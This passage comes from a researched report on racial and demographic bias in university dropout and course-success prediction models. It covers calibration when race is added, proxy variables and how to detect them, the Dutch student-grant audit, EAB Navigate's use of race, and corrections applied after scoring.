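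The evidence for the degree model is weaker. The two groups' success rates looked similar through the lower and middle bands, with large gaps only near the top. Bird and colleagues point out that low completion rates can hide significant differences on a chart. But the 0.7-percentage-point difference they report for the riskiest 30% is between averages for all the selected students, and it may arise partly because Black students were concentrated at the very lowest scores. The difference also matters little to advisers in practice, since about 96% of the selected students in both groups did not finish.

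*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a summary that avoids the problem. The summary adds up the gaps between the groups' success rates at each score, giving more weight to scores at which both groups are well represented. In the invented example every gap is zero, so the sum would be zero too.

### What happened when race was added

Bird and colleagues then retrained each model with race as a predictor. In the course model, calibration bias fell, and it fell most when the college selected only the riskiest students. The coefficient on being Black was about −0.3, which lowers the odds of success by roughly a quarter. If a student in the comparison group had a 75% predicted chance of passing, an otherwise identical Black student would have a 69% chance. The model without race could not make this adjustment.

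Overall accuracy did not change. The AUC was 0.777 for Black students and 0.801 for White students, both with and without race. A college that compared only these figures would have missed the improvement in calibration, because adding race mainly shifted predictions for Black students relative to those for White students, and an AUC calculated within one group does not measure that shift.

In the degree model, adding race slightly increased the measured bias. Race added almost no information about who would finish beyond what the other predictors provided. The coefficient on being Black was −0.03, which was not statistically significant and would lower a 34% predicted chance of finishing to about 33%.

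The near-zero coefficient also gives reason to doubt that the degree model's measured bias was mostly miscalibration. If the model had seriously overstated Black students' chances at all scores, race should have been a useful predictor. The bias could still be real if the model erred in opposite directions at different scores, or if some predictors worked differently for Black students, because a single coefficient cannot capture either pattern.

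To allow for such differences, Bird and colleagues trained separate models for Black and White students. The separate course models had less bias than the base model, but the separate degree models had significantly more at cut-offs up to the 50th percentile. The models for the two groups used mostly the same predictors, but with different weights. In the degree models, for example, the coefficient on college credits earned before enrolment was more than twice as large for White students.

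Bird and colleagues attribute the worse result partly to a change in the distribution of scores. They write that the race-specific models place exactly 10% of Black students in the bottom tenth, while the base degree model placed significantly more there. The share would be exactly 10% if they ranked each group separately. In that case, some of the added bias would come from selecting the same share of each group, and a college that ranked both groups together by probability might get a better result.

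According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, leaving out a protected attribute that improves predictions will generally produce unjustified disparities, but analysts can safely remove one that doesn't. This rule fits the main contrast between the two models, since race improved calibration in the course model and added almost nothing to the degree model. A college cannot tell in advance whether race will improve its predictions, because the same researchers found both results using the same student records.

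The medical study *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* found a result like the one for courses. Adding race to a risk score raised the Black share of the higher-risk half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%. Critics had worried that adding race would instead move Black patients into lower-risk categories and deny them screening. The race-blind score had understated Black participants' risk, partly because their family histories of disease were less complete.

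### Which explanations held up

Bird and colleagues tested several reasons why their models might be biased.

"Success" might mean different things for Black and White students if they chose different courses or programmes. Black students were more likely to enrol in courses with high success rates and in degree programmes with low success rates. Bird and colleagues therefore trained separate models for the five most popular courses and the five most popular programmes. Bias within the courses was about the same as before, and often slightly higher. Bias varied more among the programmes, nearly disappearing in an associate degree in science, but it did not fall consistently. Differences in enrolment therefore explain little of the bias.

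A model trained mostly on White students may learn patterns that fit White students better. Bird and colleagues removed non-Black students at random until the training data contained equal numbers of Black and non-Black students. This left bias in the course model almost unchanged and increased it in the degree model among the riskiest students. Giving Black students more weight had similar results.

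This is not very surprising, because a model without race gives the same prediction to students in both groups who are otherwise alike. Changing the proportions of the two groups in the training data can raise or lower that shared prediction, but cannot produce a separate one for each group. More balanced data would help mainly if the predictors were related to the outcome differently for Black students.

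Black students in the test data were 17% more likely than White students to have only one term of enrolment in the course sample, and 25% more likely in the degree sample. New students have no college grades or completed credits, so the models have much less data on them. Calibration bias among first-term students was more than double that among returning students. Training separate models for new and returning students helped, but in most cases only slightly.

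*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) distinguishes two ways such a gap can arise. One group may include a larger share of people for whom the model errs regardless of group, or the model may err differently for otherwise similar members of the two groups. If the model were equally too optimistic about all new students, there would be a gap overall, because a larger share of Black students are new, but no gap among new students. Bird and colleagues found the largest gap among new students, so the model's errors must also have differed between similar new students of different races. One plausible reason is that college grades reflect some of the difficulties that differ by race, and a model without those grades misses them.

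Leaving out race may therefore cause more miscalibration in systems that score students on arrival. In Virginia, bias was also noticeably lower in a second-semester English course, which students typically cannot take in their first term, than in four other popular courses.

The AUC was about 3% lower for Black students than for White students in the course model and 1.5% lower in the degree model. The gap persisted in most alternative versions, including those trained on Black students alone. Bird and colleagues infer that the colleges' administrative records may be less useful for predicting Black students' success. They suggest adding high-school transcripts, surveys of new students or data from learning-management systems.

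Most, but not all, of the measures of fit support this. In the course data, Efron's R² was slightly higher for Black students (0.22 compared with 0.21), but McFadden's adjusted R² was much lower (0.23 compared with 0.44). These results are hard to reconcile for the same pair of models unless the measures respond very differently to the groups' success rates.

Poor information also explains lower accuracy better than it explains calibration bias. A model with no information about individual students could give everyone in a group the group's average, and its scores would be calibrated but useless for ranking those students. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that judges applicants only by their neighbourhood. Its scores can be calibrated for Black and White applicants even as it turns away creditworthy Black applicants because it ignores their incomes and credit histories.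 So better data on Black students would be worth having even if a college had already removed the calibration bias by adding race.

Obermeyer and colleagues found a different cause in health care. The commercial score excluded race and predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so a score calibrated for costs understated how ill Black patients were. Bird and colleagues consider this less of a concern in Virginia because they observed the outcomes they wanted to predict, passing a course or earning a credential. However, their degree outcome counts only credentials from Virginia's community colleges, so a student who transferred and completed a degree elsewhere without first earning a community college credential would count as unsuccessful.

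### Two opposite meanings of "fairer"

Bird and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues' 2021 dropout study as further evidence that including race can reduce bias, but the two teams counted opposite changes as improvements. Yu and colleagues found that adding the protected attributes moved groups with high dropout rates, such as residential minority students, down the risk list, and counted this as fairer. In Virginia's course model, adding race moved Black students up the risk list, and Bird and colleagues counted this as less bias because more of them would get help.

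Virginia's race-blind course model would therefore be the fairer one by Yu and colleagues' standard, since it rates Black students as less risky. If fairness instead means directing more help to minority students, the race-blind model at Yu and colleagues' university would be fairer. Whether deleting race looks like a good idea in either place depends on which definition of fairness the college adopts.

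Checking calibration can settle part of the disagreement by showing whether the blind model understated or overstated a group's risk. In a criminal justice example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, women in Florida with a gender-neutral risk score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. The score overstated women's risk, so including gender would lower their estimates. The blind model may likewise have overstated minority students' risk in Yu and colleagues' data. The study compared error rates and rankings but not the outcomes of students with the same score, so it does not show whether the new rankings were more accurate.

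Who benefits from any remaining error depends on how a college uses the scores. Bird and colleagues note that if a college used the degree model to choose students for an honours programme or additional financial aid, the model's bias would favour Black students. Among the highest-scoring students, Black students finished less often than White students with the same score, so some would win places ahead of White students who were more likely to graduate. If the college instead used the scores to decide which struggling students advisers should call, the same overestimate would lead advisers to miss some Black students who needed help.

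## Proxy variables in student records: how they are detected and what removing them does

Virginia's models left out race, but most of their important predictors had different averages for Black and White students. A university that wants to keep demographic information out of its model might therefore delete those predictors too. The effect depends on why a predictor differs between groups, and people use "proxy" for at least three different situations.

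### Three things people call proxies

A pure proxy predicts the outcome only because it reveals group membership. The postcode in case 3 of the invented examples is a pure proxy because it has no effect on leaving but indicates which group a student probably belongs to. Cohausz and colleagues recommend treating a known pure proxy like a demographic variable.

A mediator is a variable that differs between groups and also affects success. Cohausz and colleagues give the example of recommendation letters for graduate school, which tend to praise women for compassion and men for ability. If committees rely on the letters, they admit fewer women. Deleting gender from a model that predicts admission would then change little, because the letters already differ by gender. Prior grades and test scores can also be mediators in a retention model.

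Joint proxies are variables that each reveal little about a student's group but together reveal a lot. Suppose a group makes up 20% of students, and three variables each have a value that is three times as common inside the group as outside it. A student with one of these values has a 43% chance of belonging to the group. If the variables are independent within each group, a student with all three has an 87% chance. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses Barocas and Selbst's term "redundant encodings" for group information that is also present in other data in this way.

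An analyst can tell a pure proxy from a mediator by checking whether the variable still predicts success among students of the same group who are alike on the other predictors. A pure proxy would not predict success among these students. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), the US Federal Reserve similarly defines a proxy in lending as a variable that predicts the outcome only through its association with a demographic group. The check requires group data, and its result can depend on which attribute defines the group. For example, a postcode might predict dropout among students of the same race, but only because it reveals their family income.

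Few student records fit one category everywhere.

| Variable | What it may reveal | What else it may measure |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Race, family income | Length of commute, quality of local schools |
| First language | National origin | Difficulty with the language of instruction |
| Part-time status | Sex, age, caring duties | Slower progress toward a degree |
| Receipt of aid | Family income | Shortage of money, or relief from it |
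| Prior grades | Race, family income | Preparation for the course |
| Missing data | Whichever group more often lacks the record | A gap in the college's own data |

What a variable stands in for can depend on the other predictors in the model. The Ontario model includes scores for reading and speaking English, so anything first language adds to the prediction is less likely to reflect English ability and more likely to reflect national origin. McConvey and colleagues found that the Ontario records did not meaningfully categorize source of funding beyond whether a student was domestic or international, so that variable may not measure financial strain as its name suggests.

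Using part-time status can disadvantage a group even when it describes a real difference between people. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, cite a 2012 pensions ruling by the European Union's highest court. The court found that treating part-time workers differently was indirect discrimination, because women made up more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain.

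Missing data should also be checked as a possible proxy. Jaquette and Salazar (2024), in *A Sociological Analysis of Structural Racism in “Student List” Lead Generation Products*, analysed a national survey of 16,530 American students who were in ninth grade in 2009. Their figures imply that about 66% of Hispanic students, 61% of Black students and 51% of White students never took a college entrance exam. A model that uses "no test score" as a predictor could therefore pick up some information about race. In the Open University data that Cohausz and colleagues used, by contrast, assessment scores were missing when a course had no assessment, so a missing score reflected the course rather than the student.

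### Predicting the protected attribute from everything else

An analyst can look for all the proxies in a dataset at once by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining predictors. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses the AUC to measure how well such models perform, though none of its datasets concerned students. The AUC was 0.93 for predicting sex in a census dataset used to predict income, and 0.69 for predicting race in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants.

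This test can detect joint proxies if the second model is flexible enough to combine variables. A high AUC means that the records contain group information, but the retention model may not use it. Yu and colleagues' version of the test recovered some information about gender but little about the other three attributes.

A low AUC can also be misleading, because it averages over all students. Sharma, a researcher at the lending company Upstart, simulated 10,000 people, 20% of whom belonged to a group. In one simulation, 1% of records contained a rare value, and about 92% of the people with that value belonged to the group. The AUC was still only 0.51, close to guessing. In student records, a rare birthplace could similarly reveal the group membership of a few students while hardly changing the AUC.

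Sharma's alternative examines one variable at a time and looks for the value, or range of values, with the highest share of group members. It flags the variable if that share reaches a threshold T:

T = B·π ÷ (1 − π + B·π)

Here π is the group's share of all students, and a value counts as a proxy for the group if it is at least B times as common inside the group as outside it. If B is 3, a postcode is a proxy for a group that makes up 10% of students when at least 25% of the students living there belong to it. For a group that makes up half of all students, the threshold is 75%. A single fixed percentage for every group would require much stronger evidence for a small group than for a large one.

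The choice of B is a judgment. An analyst who checks hundreds of small postcodes will also find some high shares by chance, and Sharma recommends confidence intervals and corrections for multiple tests. Because the method tests one variable at a time, it misses combinations of variables that act as a proxy together. None of the three variables in the earlier example would exceed a threshold of B = 4, although together they identify most group members who have all three values.

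### Comparing coefficients and tracing the gap

Two further methods examine the retention model itself. One fits the model with and without the protected attribute and compares each predictor's coefficients. The other calculates how much each predictor contributes to the difference between the groups' average predicted risks. In a linear model, this contribution is the predictor's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages on that predictor.

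The next table shows both methods applied to case 3, using a linear regression. At the same grades, group B's risk is 10 points higher than group A's.

| | Coefficient without group | Coefficient with group | Contribution to the gap, without group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low grades | 41.3 points | 40 points | 12.4 points |
| Group B postcode | 7.7 points | 0 points | 6.2 points |
| Membership of group B | not included | 10 points | not included |

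The postcode coefficient falls to zero when the model includes group, which shows that postcode is a pure proxy for group. The coefficient on grades barely changes, yet grades account for two-thirds of the 18.5-point gap in predicted risk. An analyst who only compared coefficients would find the postcode proxy but miss grades, the larger source of the gap. In case 1, no coefficient would change, even though the false alarm rates are unequal.

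Jaquette and Salazar describe a model that reconstructs Moody's credit ratings of American cities. Once the model included median family income, the share of Black residents no longer predicted a city's rating. Race and ratings were still related, but income accounted for the relationship.

Tracing contributions identifies the predictors that create the gap but cannot show whether the gap is justified. The grades in case 3 contribute mostly because students with low grades leave more often. When two predictors are closely correlated, their coefficients can vary widely between samples, so the split between them is unreliable even if their combined contribution is stable. Decision trees have no single coefficient for each predictor, so analysts have to approximate the contributions.

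A predictor's overall importance is a poor measure of how much it contributes to the gap between groups. Cohausz and colleagues found that demographic variables accounted for 26% of the total importance in an XGBoost model of Portuguese pupils' grades, although including them did not improve its predictions.

### Do academic records already carry the demographic information?

Cohausz and colleagues tested indirectly, in the *Journal of Educational Data Mining*, whether study-related variables contain demographic information. They sorted the predictors in four public datasets into demographic variables and study-related ones, such as past grades, absences and clicks on course websites. They then trained models on each set alone and on both together, and tested every model on five different fifths of the data. If demographic variables predict the outcome on their own but add nothing to the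 study-related variables, the study-related variables must already contain the demographic information that is useful for prediction.

The table gives the results for XGBoost. The first two rows show the typical error in the predicted score, where lower is better. The last two show the F1 score, where higher is better.

| | No predictors | Demographic only | Study-related only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
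| Colombian engineering students (error) | 23.11 | 20.43 | 14.39 | 14.28 |
| Portuguese school pupils (error) | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Pupils mostly in Kuwait and Jordan (F1) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Open University students (F1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the data from Kuwait and Jordan, as in the Colombian data, demographic variables clearly helped prediction on their own but added almost nothing when combined with academic records. In the Portuguese and Open University data, demographic variables predicted so little that they held hardly any predictive information for the academic records to also contain.

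The models without demographic variables still produced different predictions for some groups. When Open University students were grouped by previous education, the lowest group's rate of predicted success was 0.65 times the highest group's, even though the model no longer received that variable. The same ratio for gender was 0.97, so study behaviour seems to have carried information about educational background but not much about gender. The lowest ratio in the Kuwait and Jordan data, 0.33 for place of birth, is less reliable because it compares the extremes among several small groups in a dataset of 480 pupils.

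The researchers did not test whether academic records can predict students' demographic characteristics. Family income can add nothing to a dropout prediction that already uses grades, even if grades don't reveal which students are poor.

### Auditing when the university does not know students' groups

All of these tests require data on group membership, which privacy law often restricts. Some auditors estimate membership instead, as American lenders commonly do when they infer race from surnames and addresses. Wang and colleagues warn that these estimates may not match the real groups in a dataset, so an audit that uses them can reach different conclusions from one that uses the true groups. Sharma points out that inferred membership pulls each area's estimate toward the overall average, which makes strong proxies look weaker. Estimating race from addresses is a particular problem in an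 audit of postcodes, because the auditor may mistake a difference between neighbourhoods for a difference between races.

A Dutch case from student finance, rather than retention, shows what an auditor can do with group statistics but no data on individuals' backgrounds. From 2012 to 2023, the Executive Agency for Education (DUO) scored students who received a grant for living away from their parents. Staff used the scores to help decide whose address to investigate. The scores depended mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. A 19-year-old who lived five to ten kilometres from her parents scored 78 (high risk) if she was in the lowest levels of vocational education and 52 (not high risk) if she was at university.

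Holstege and colleagues analysed data on more than 250,000 students from 2014 and 2019, using software that searches for groups flagged as high-risk at different rates. The software starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which flags vary most, provided that both parts remain large enough and at least one has a flag rate no lower than before. The researchers formed the clusters using 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%, because differences found by searching could be due to chance. The table shows the 2014 results for the 214,599 students whose distance from their parents was known.

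| Cluster | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| More often in vocational education and living near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| All at university, typically far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The last column comes from the national statistics office, which counted students by migration background for each of the 160 combinations of education, age and distance. Each combination belonged to one cluster, so the researchers could estimate every cluster's make-up without knowing any individual student's background.

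These counts connect the scores to ethnicity. The software formed clusters from the same three characteristics that determined the scores, so it was almost bound to find clusters with different flag rates. Holstege and colleagues accept that clustering cannot establish discrimination and present it as a starting point for experts.

The clusters also overstate the difference between the demographic groups. If high-risk labels were equally common for both backgrounds within each cluster, about 28% of students with a non-European background would have received one, compared with 18% of the others. The real gap could be larger, because backgrounds probably also differed within clusters. For instance, students aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents disproportionately had a non-European background, although young students in general did not.

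The audit compared only flag rates, not false alarms or misses, because DUO knew whether it had awarded the grant correctly for just 3,179 students whom staff had reviewed. In 2024 the Dutch government apologized for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

A university could request similar counts from a statistics office, but the method is better suited to models with few predictors. The Ontario model's 46 predictors would produce far more combinations than the college has students, and an office that protects privacy would withhold counts for the smallest groups, as the Dutch office did.

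### Proxies in recruitment lists

Jaquette and Salazar studied another use of student data, the lists of names that colleges buy to recruit applicants. Colleges select names using filters such as test scores, grades and zip codes. Students left off a list don't get the college's letters and emails, so they are harmed by being excluded, as students are when an early-warning system that leads to useful help fails to flag them.

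The researchers call a filter a "racialized input" if it correlates with race because of past exclusion, as zip codes do through housing segregation. They first used the national survey to simulate purchases. Students in the poorest fifth of their state's zip codes were 27% Black and 31% Hispanic, compared with 8% and 13% in the richest tenth.

A list limited to students with both a B average or higher and a test score above 1050 was 72% White, 10% Hispanic and 3% Black. When the list was further restricted to the poorest zip codes, it was still 72% White, with 9% Hispanic and 7% Black students, because the academic filters had removed most of the Black and Hispanic students in those areas. A college that used all these filters and then deleted the zip codes would therefore still have a very unequal list.

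Jaquette and Salazar also obtained records of 830 lists that 14 public universities had bought. One university selected students by grades, test scores and a filter called Segment, which sorts neighbourhoods and high schools partly by past college attendance. In the New York area, 1% of the students on its lists were Black and 8% Hispanic, compared with 26% and 34% of public high-school students. Another set of purchases used test scores and intended major to find women interested in science and engineering. Of the 821 women selected in the New York area, none identified as Black and one identified as Hispanic.

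The purchases combined several filters, so these figures do not show how much each one contributed. The survey cohort predates the spread of test-optional admissions, and the researchers could not see which students had opted out of the lists. The study measured who received attention from colleges but did not test whether the filters predicted success.

### What deleting proxies costs

Deleting a proxy usually removes some useful information. In data on Californian incomes, Sharma's test identified education level as a proxy for one racial category, because people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to belong to it. Removing education reduced the model's AUC slightly, from 0.896 to 0.887, but the effect on particular people can be larger.

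Even a pure proxy can make predictions more accurate when the model does not include group membership, as the postcode does in case 3. Deleting the postcode would make the model understate the risk of high-grade students in group B even further. If the university uses the model to decide which students to help, it would then be more likely to miss these students.

Deleting a mediator does much more harm. In case 1, the university flags all 700 students with low grades and reaches 350 of the 480 who will leave. Without grades, the model would give every student the same score. If the university then chose 700 students at random, it would reach about 168 leavers. The groups would have equal error rates, but about 182 more students would leave without being contacted.

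The argument for deleting proxies is strongest when the recorded outcomes are wrong for one group. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by changing good outcomes to bad ones for a disadvantaged group in the training data and leaving the test data correct. In the census data, where sex was easy to infer from other predictors, changing a fifth of women's good outcomes widened the gap between men and women in the share of good outcomes correctly predicted from 0.08 to 0.21, and changing all of them widened it to 0.55. In the COMPAS data, where race was harder to infer, even changing all of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes barely changed the gap. Removing the strongest proxies from the census data one by one reduced the effect of the false outcomes on the gap.

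If a college wrongly counts transfers as failures, and the students who transfer out come mainly from one disadvantaged group, a model with strong proxies for group membership can apply this false pattern to that group alone. Without those proxies, the model may spread the error across everyone, so a smaller gap between groups can partly reflect worse predictions for the other group. The college might still prefer this, but correcting the outcome data would be better if it can find out who transferred.

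Universities can also alter a proxy instead of deleting it, as the disparate impact remover does. Sharma's version uses the other predictors to calculate a correction to each person's value, so that no range of values strongly indicates one group. With the Californian data, one form of the method kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that education had contributed, and it kept less at stronger settings. Variables can still act as proxies in combination, because the correction depends on group information in the other variables.

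It is also not obvious when to stop deleting variables. In their experiment, Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxy, tested again, and continued until the remaining variables predicted group no better than guessing. In case 3, this procedure would first delete the postcode, reducing the AUC for predicting group from 0.93 to 0.65. Grades alone would still predict group better than guessing, so the next step would be to delete grades, the model's only useful academic predictor.

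A university could remove fewer variables by deleting only those that fail to predict success within demographic groups. That rule would remove the postcode and keep grades, but it would also keep a mediator that reflects unequal schooling. Lenders face the same choice with credit scores. The scores differ between demographic groups, but Sharma notes that the industry accepts them as legitimate inputs.

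## Systems bought from vendors: public records and tests of what a university can fix

A university can delete a proxy only if it controls the model, and many universities buy theirs. McConvey and colleagues describe two kinds of vendor system. Turnkey platforms, such as EAB's Navigate360 and Civitas Learning, supply finished predictions. Automated machine-learning platforms, such as DataRobot and H2O.ai, take a college's data, then choose the algorithm and prepare the predictors with little human involvement. The Ontario college bought the second kind. Its data scientists could not adjust the algorithms the platform selected, and could try to improve the model only by adding new data.

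### What public records showed about EAB Navigate

In March 2021 The Markup, an American news organization that investigates technology, published an investigation of Navigate, advising software from the education company EAB that more than 500 colleges used. The reporter, Todd Feathers, had obtained documents and student risk data through public-records requests. *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), the editor's summary, reports that documents from four large public universities (Massachusetts Amherst, Wisconsin–Milwaukee, Houston and Texas A&M) listed race as a predictor, in some cases a "high impact predictor". The software rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of White students.

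The universities released different amounts of information. Feathers (2020), in *UMass EAB data request*, asked for the number of students at each risk level by race, gender, major and grades, and for EAB's descriptions of the model. The university supplied most of the counts but withheld every figure of 20 or below. It provided no table of risk by race and major because the numbers were too small. That table would have been useful because critics feared that advisers would steer Black students out of science. An administrator said the university did not have the model descriptions, and EAB asked it to withhold them as trade secrets.

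Milwaukee did release its model description, EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020). The model estimates whether a student will return for the next regular term or graduate before then. EAB trained it on degree-seeking students who entered between 2006 and 2018, using separate logistic regressions for students at different stages.

| Students | Race and ethnicity | Some of the other high-impact predictors |
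|---|---|---|
| Not yet enrolled | High impact | Type of admission, high-school grades and rank |
| First day | High impact | Type of admission, credits attempted, average outcome of students in the same major |
| 1–60 credits | Lower impact | Cumulative grades, terms completed, credits attempted |
| 61–120 credits | Lower impact | Cumulative grades, rank within the major |
| More than 120 credits | Lower impact | Cumulative grades, age at entry |

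EAB calls a predictor "high impact" if it accounts for more than 5% of the variance in scores among students at that stage. That can mean a large effect on a small group. For example, if a group makes up 10% of students and scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, group membership would have to shift every member's score by about 11 points to account for 5% of the variance, enough to move many students across a cut-off.

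The model's AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.67 for a model that used only cumulative grades. If advisers contacted the quarter of students the model ranked as most at risk, they would reach 47% of those who left, compared with 35% using grades alone. The published figures imply that about a quarter of the test students left, so roughly half of the students contacted would have stayed without help.

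EAB checked the model separately for students with different numbers of credits, for transfer students and for students in two grade bands. It did not compare racial groups or men and women, and it assessed calibration for the student body as a whole. *Student Success Collaborative predictive model report (University of Wisconsin - Milwaukee)* records that Feathers had asked for any study of how the scores performed across demographic groups. Race strongly affected new students' scores, but without such a study Milwaukee had no evidence about whether those scores were equally accurate for each race.

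### What a gap in flag rates can prove

The Markup compared flag rates, since a high-risk rating is a flag. The next table shows three invented universities that each flag 5% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap as wide as the largest The Markup found.

| | Left | Flagged | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University 1, group A | 4% | 5% | 2% | 20% | 64% |
| University 1, group B | 23% | 20% | 2% | 20% | 93% |
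| University 2, group A | 10% | 5% | 3% | 75% | 50% |
| University 2, group B | 16% | 20% | 12% | 39% | 50% |
| University 3, group A | 12% | 5% | 2% | 75% | 60% |
| University 3, group B | 12% | 20% | 16% | 50% | 30% |

An auditor cannot tell these three universities apart from flag rates alone. University 1's model has the same error rates in both groups. University 2's error rates differ between groups, but its scores exactly match students' actual risk, which is 50% for flagged students and 8% for all others in either group. At University 3, both groups leave at the same rate, but flags are half as reliable for group B, which would be strong evidence that the model overstates that group's risk.

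With one more number, flag rates become more informative. If two groups have the same false alarm rate f and the same miss rate m, then in each group:

flag rate = f + (1 − m − f) × base rate

If a model does better than guessing and has equal error rates for two groups, the ratio between the groups' flag rates can be no larger than the ratio between their dropout rates. So if Black students at a university left twice as often as White students but were rated high-risk four times as often, the model's error rates for the two groups could not be equal. The scores might still be well calibrated, as at University 2. A university can run this check with the dropout rates it already has.

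In a later investigation of Wisconsin's public schools, The Markup could also compare predictions with outcomes. The state sends schools a list rating each pupil's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), predictions that a pupil would not graduate on time were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. They were wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils. Because this was a different system, used in schools, the evidence missing on Navigate is still missing.

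### Texas A&M drops race

EAB executive Ed Venit told The Markup that universities choose which variables to use, and that the option to include race was meant to highlight disparities and "prod schools to take action". But a university can see those disparities by comparing outcomes by race, without giving race to the model. Three of the four universities said they did not know exactly how EAB's algorithms weighed race.

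Navigate's Major Explorer function also shows how a student's risk might decrease in another field of study. Experts told The Markup that this feature, combined with the disparity in scores, was likely to push Black students out of science and mathematics. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Universities Use Software That Assigns Race as a High Impact Predictor* quotes Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warned that even a well-meant use of race can quickly lead to further harm.

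Race may not be the only problem with that feature. In Milwaukee's model, the average outcome of students in the same major is a high-impact predictor at most stages. If Major Explorer uses the same scores, moving to a major whose students do well would lower a student's predicted risk even if the move did nothing to help that student, and deleting race would not change this. EAB warns in its model report that its predictors are not necessarily causes.

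Texas A&M responded by removing the risk scores from advisers' dashboards and asking EAB for new models without race, according to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation*. Texas A&M's administrators had not known that the model used race. Houston made no changes, and at Massachusetts Amherst, some staff appeared to lose access to the scores while at least one professor could still see them.

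The Markup reported Texas A&M's decision but no measurement of its effect. A simple comparison of dropout rates before and after would not measure that effect, because the university simultaneously changed the variables in the model and whether advisers could see the scores.

If Texas A&M's model resembled Milwaukee's, deleting race would probably change mainly the scores of new students, for whom the model has no college grades. Those scores would not necessarily become more accurate. In Virginia, the course model without race understated the risk of low-scoring Black students, and adding race improved its calibration. Navigate may have overstated or understated risk. Iris Palmer of the think tank New America told The Markup that removing race would not necessarily improve matters, because combinations of zip code, high school and family income can reveal it.

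EAB or Texas A&M could have tested the change by scoring the same past students with both models and comparing each set of scores with the students' actual outcomes. EAB is well placed to do this because it builds models for many universities and lets each one decide whether to include race.

### What EAB advises its customers

After the investigation, an EAB spokesperson told The Markup that universities disagreed about the value of demographic data and that the company was reviewing its use with them. A year later, in *8 Essential Predictive Models for Higher Education* (2022), EAB advised colleges to consider the implications of using variables such as ethnicity or income, so that a model does not produce discriminatory outcomes. It also warned of "stand-in variables", such as whether an applicant lives in a rural or metropolitan area, which can represent a social category as well as a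 location. Both warnings appear in passages about recruitment but apply equally to retention.

EAB says an equitable model is transparent, broadly scoped, intentional and responsive. In practice, a college should be able to examine the variables and methods, welcome suggestions for new variables, have a committee from several departments review the model, and choose a vendor that allows changes. None of the four characteristics requires comparing errors between groups, so a model could meet all of them and still miss far more struggling students in one group than in another. Adding variables also gives a model more possible proxies for demographic ones.

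The advice on transparency improves on the situation at Massachusetts Amherst, which did not hold a description of its own model. But EAB's white paper recommends openness to a college's stakeholders, whereas EAB's trade-secret claim was about disclosure to the public. A college could discuss every variable with its vendor under a confidentiality agreement without outside researchers seeing any of them. EAB reports in *Student Success and Retention* that more than 850 institutions now work with it on student success, though some may not use its risk scores.

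### Six corrections that leave the model alone

A university that cannot change a model can still change what it does with the scores. McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of doing this. They could not experiment on the vendor's system, so they trained their replica on the Ontario records, then tested each method without inspecting or retraining the replica. The replica's AUC was 0.863 after they adjusted its probabilities. The exact error rates are specific to the replica.

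Like the college's own system, the replica used demographic predictors. McConvey and colleagues did not train a version without them, so their results show what a university can fix after the system scores students, but not what removing the variables would have done.

Gándara and colleagues had tested corrections made before or during training. The six corrections here all come later:

- **GetFair** looks for a single cut-off, shared by all groups, that balances accuracy against a fairness measure.
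- **Decoupled classifiers** fit a separate conversion from score to probability for each group.
- **Reject option** changes the labels of borderline students, here those with a 40% to 60% chance of success. It removes flags from the group it treats as disadvantaged and adds them to the others.
- **Modification with bias scores** reverses predictions that appear closely tied to group membership, until a gap between groups falls within a set limit.
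- **Bias mitigation** trains a second model on the college's data to estimate how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some predictions accordingly.
- **Group-balanced conformal prediction**, as adapted for this study, gives each group its own cut-off so that the same share of every group is flagged.

All six need students' group labels, at least during setup, so a university that had erased demographic data from its records could not use any of the six.

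The paper counts a prediction of success as positive, so the next table converts its residency results into false alarm and miss rates. The table lists domestic students first, then international students.

| Correction | Flagged | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% / 8% | 8% / 2% | 44% / 56% | – |
| GetFair | 21% / 8% | 5% / 2% | 50% / 56% | 942 |
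| Decoupled classifiers | 24% / 8% | 8% / 2% | 44% / 56% | 0 |
| Reject option, smaller group favoured | 29% / 8% | 12% / 2% | 38% / 58% | 1,141 |
| Reject option, group with more flags favoured | 21% / 12% | 5% / 4% | 50% / 46% | 1,579 |
| Modification with bias scores | 24% / 9% | 8% / 2% | 44% / 55% | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | 24% / 4% | 8% / 1% | 44% / 77% | 706 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 53% / 56% | 37% / 50% | 16% / 9% | 15,485 |

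Some corrections had little effect. Decoupled classifiers changed no predictions for residency or gender and only 23 of 42,138 for age. The replica's probabilities were already adjusted, so a separate conversion for each group put the cut-off in almost the same place. GetFair changed more predictions but could not close the gaps, because moving one shared cut-off does not remove the difference between groups' scores.

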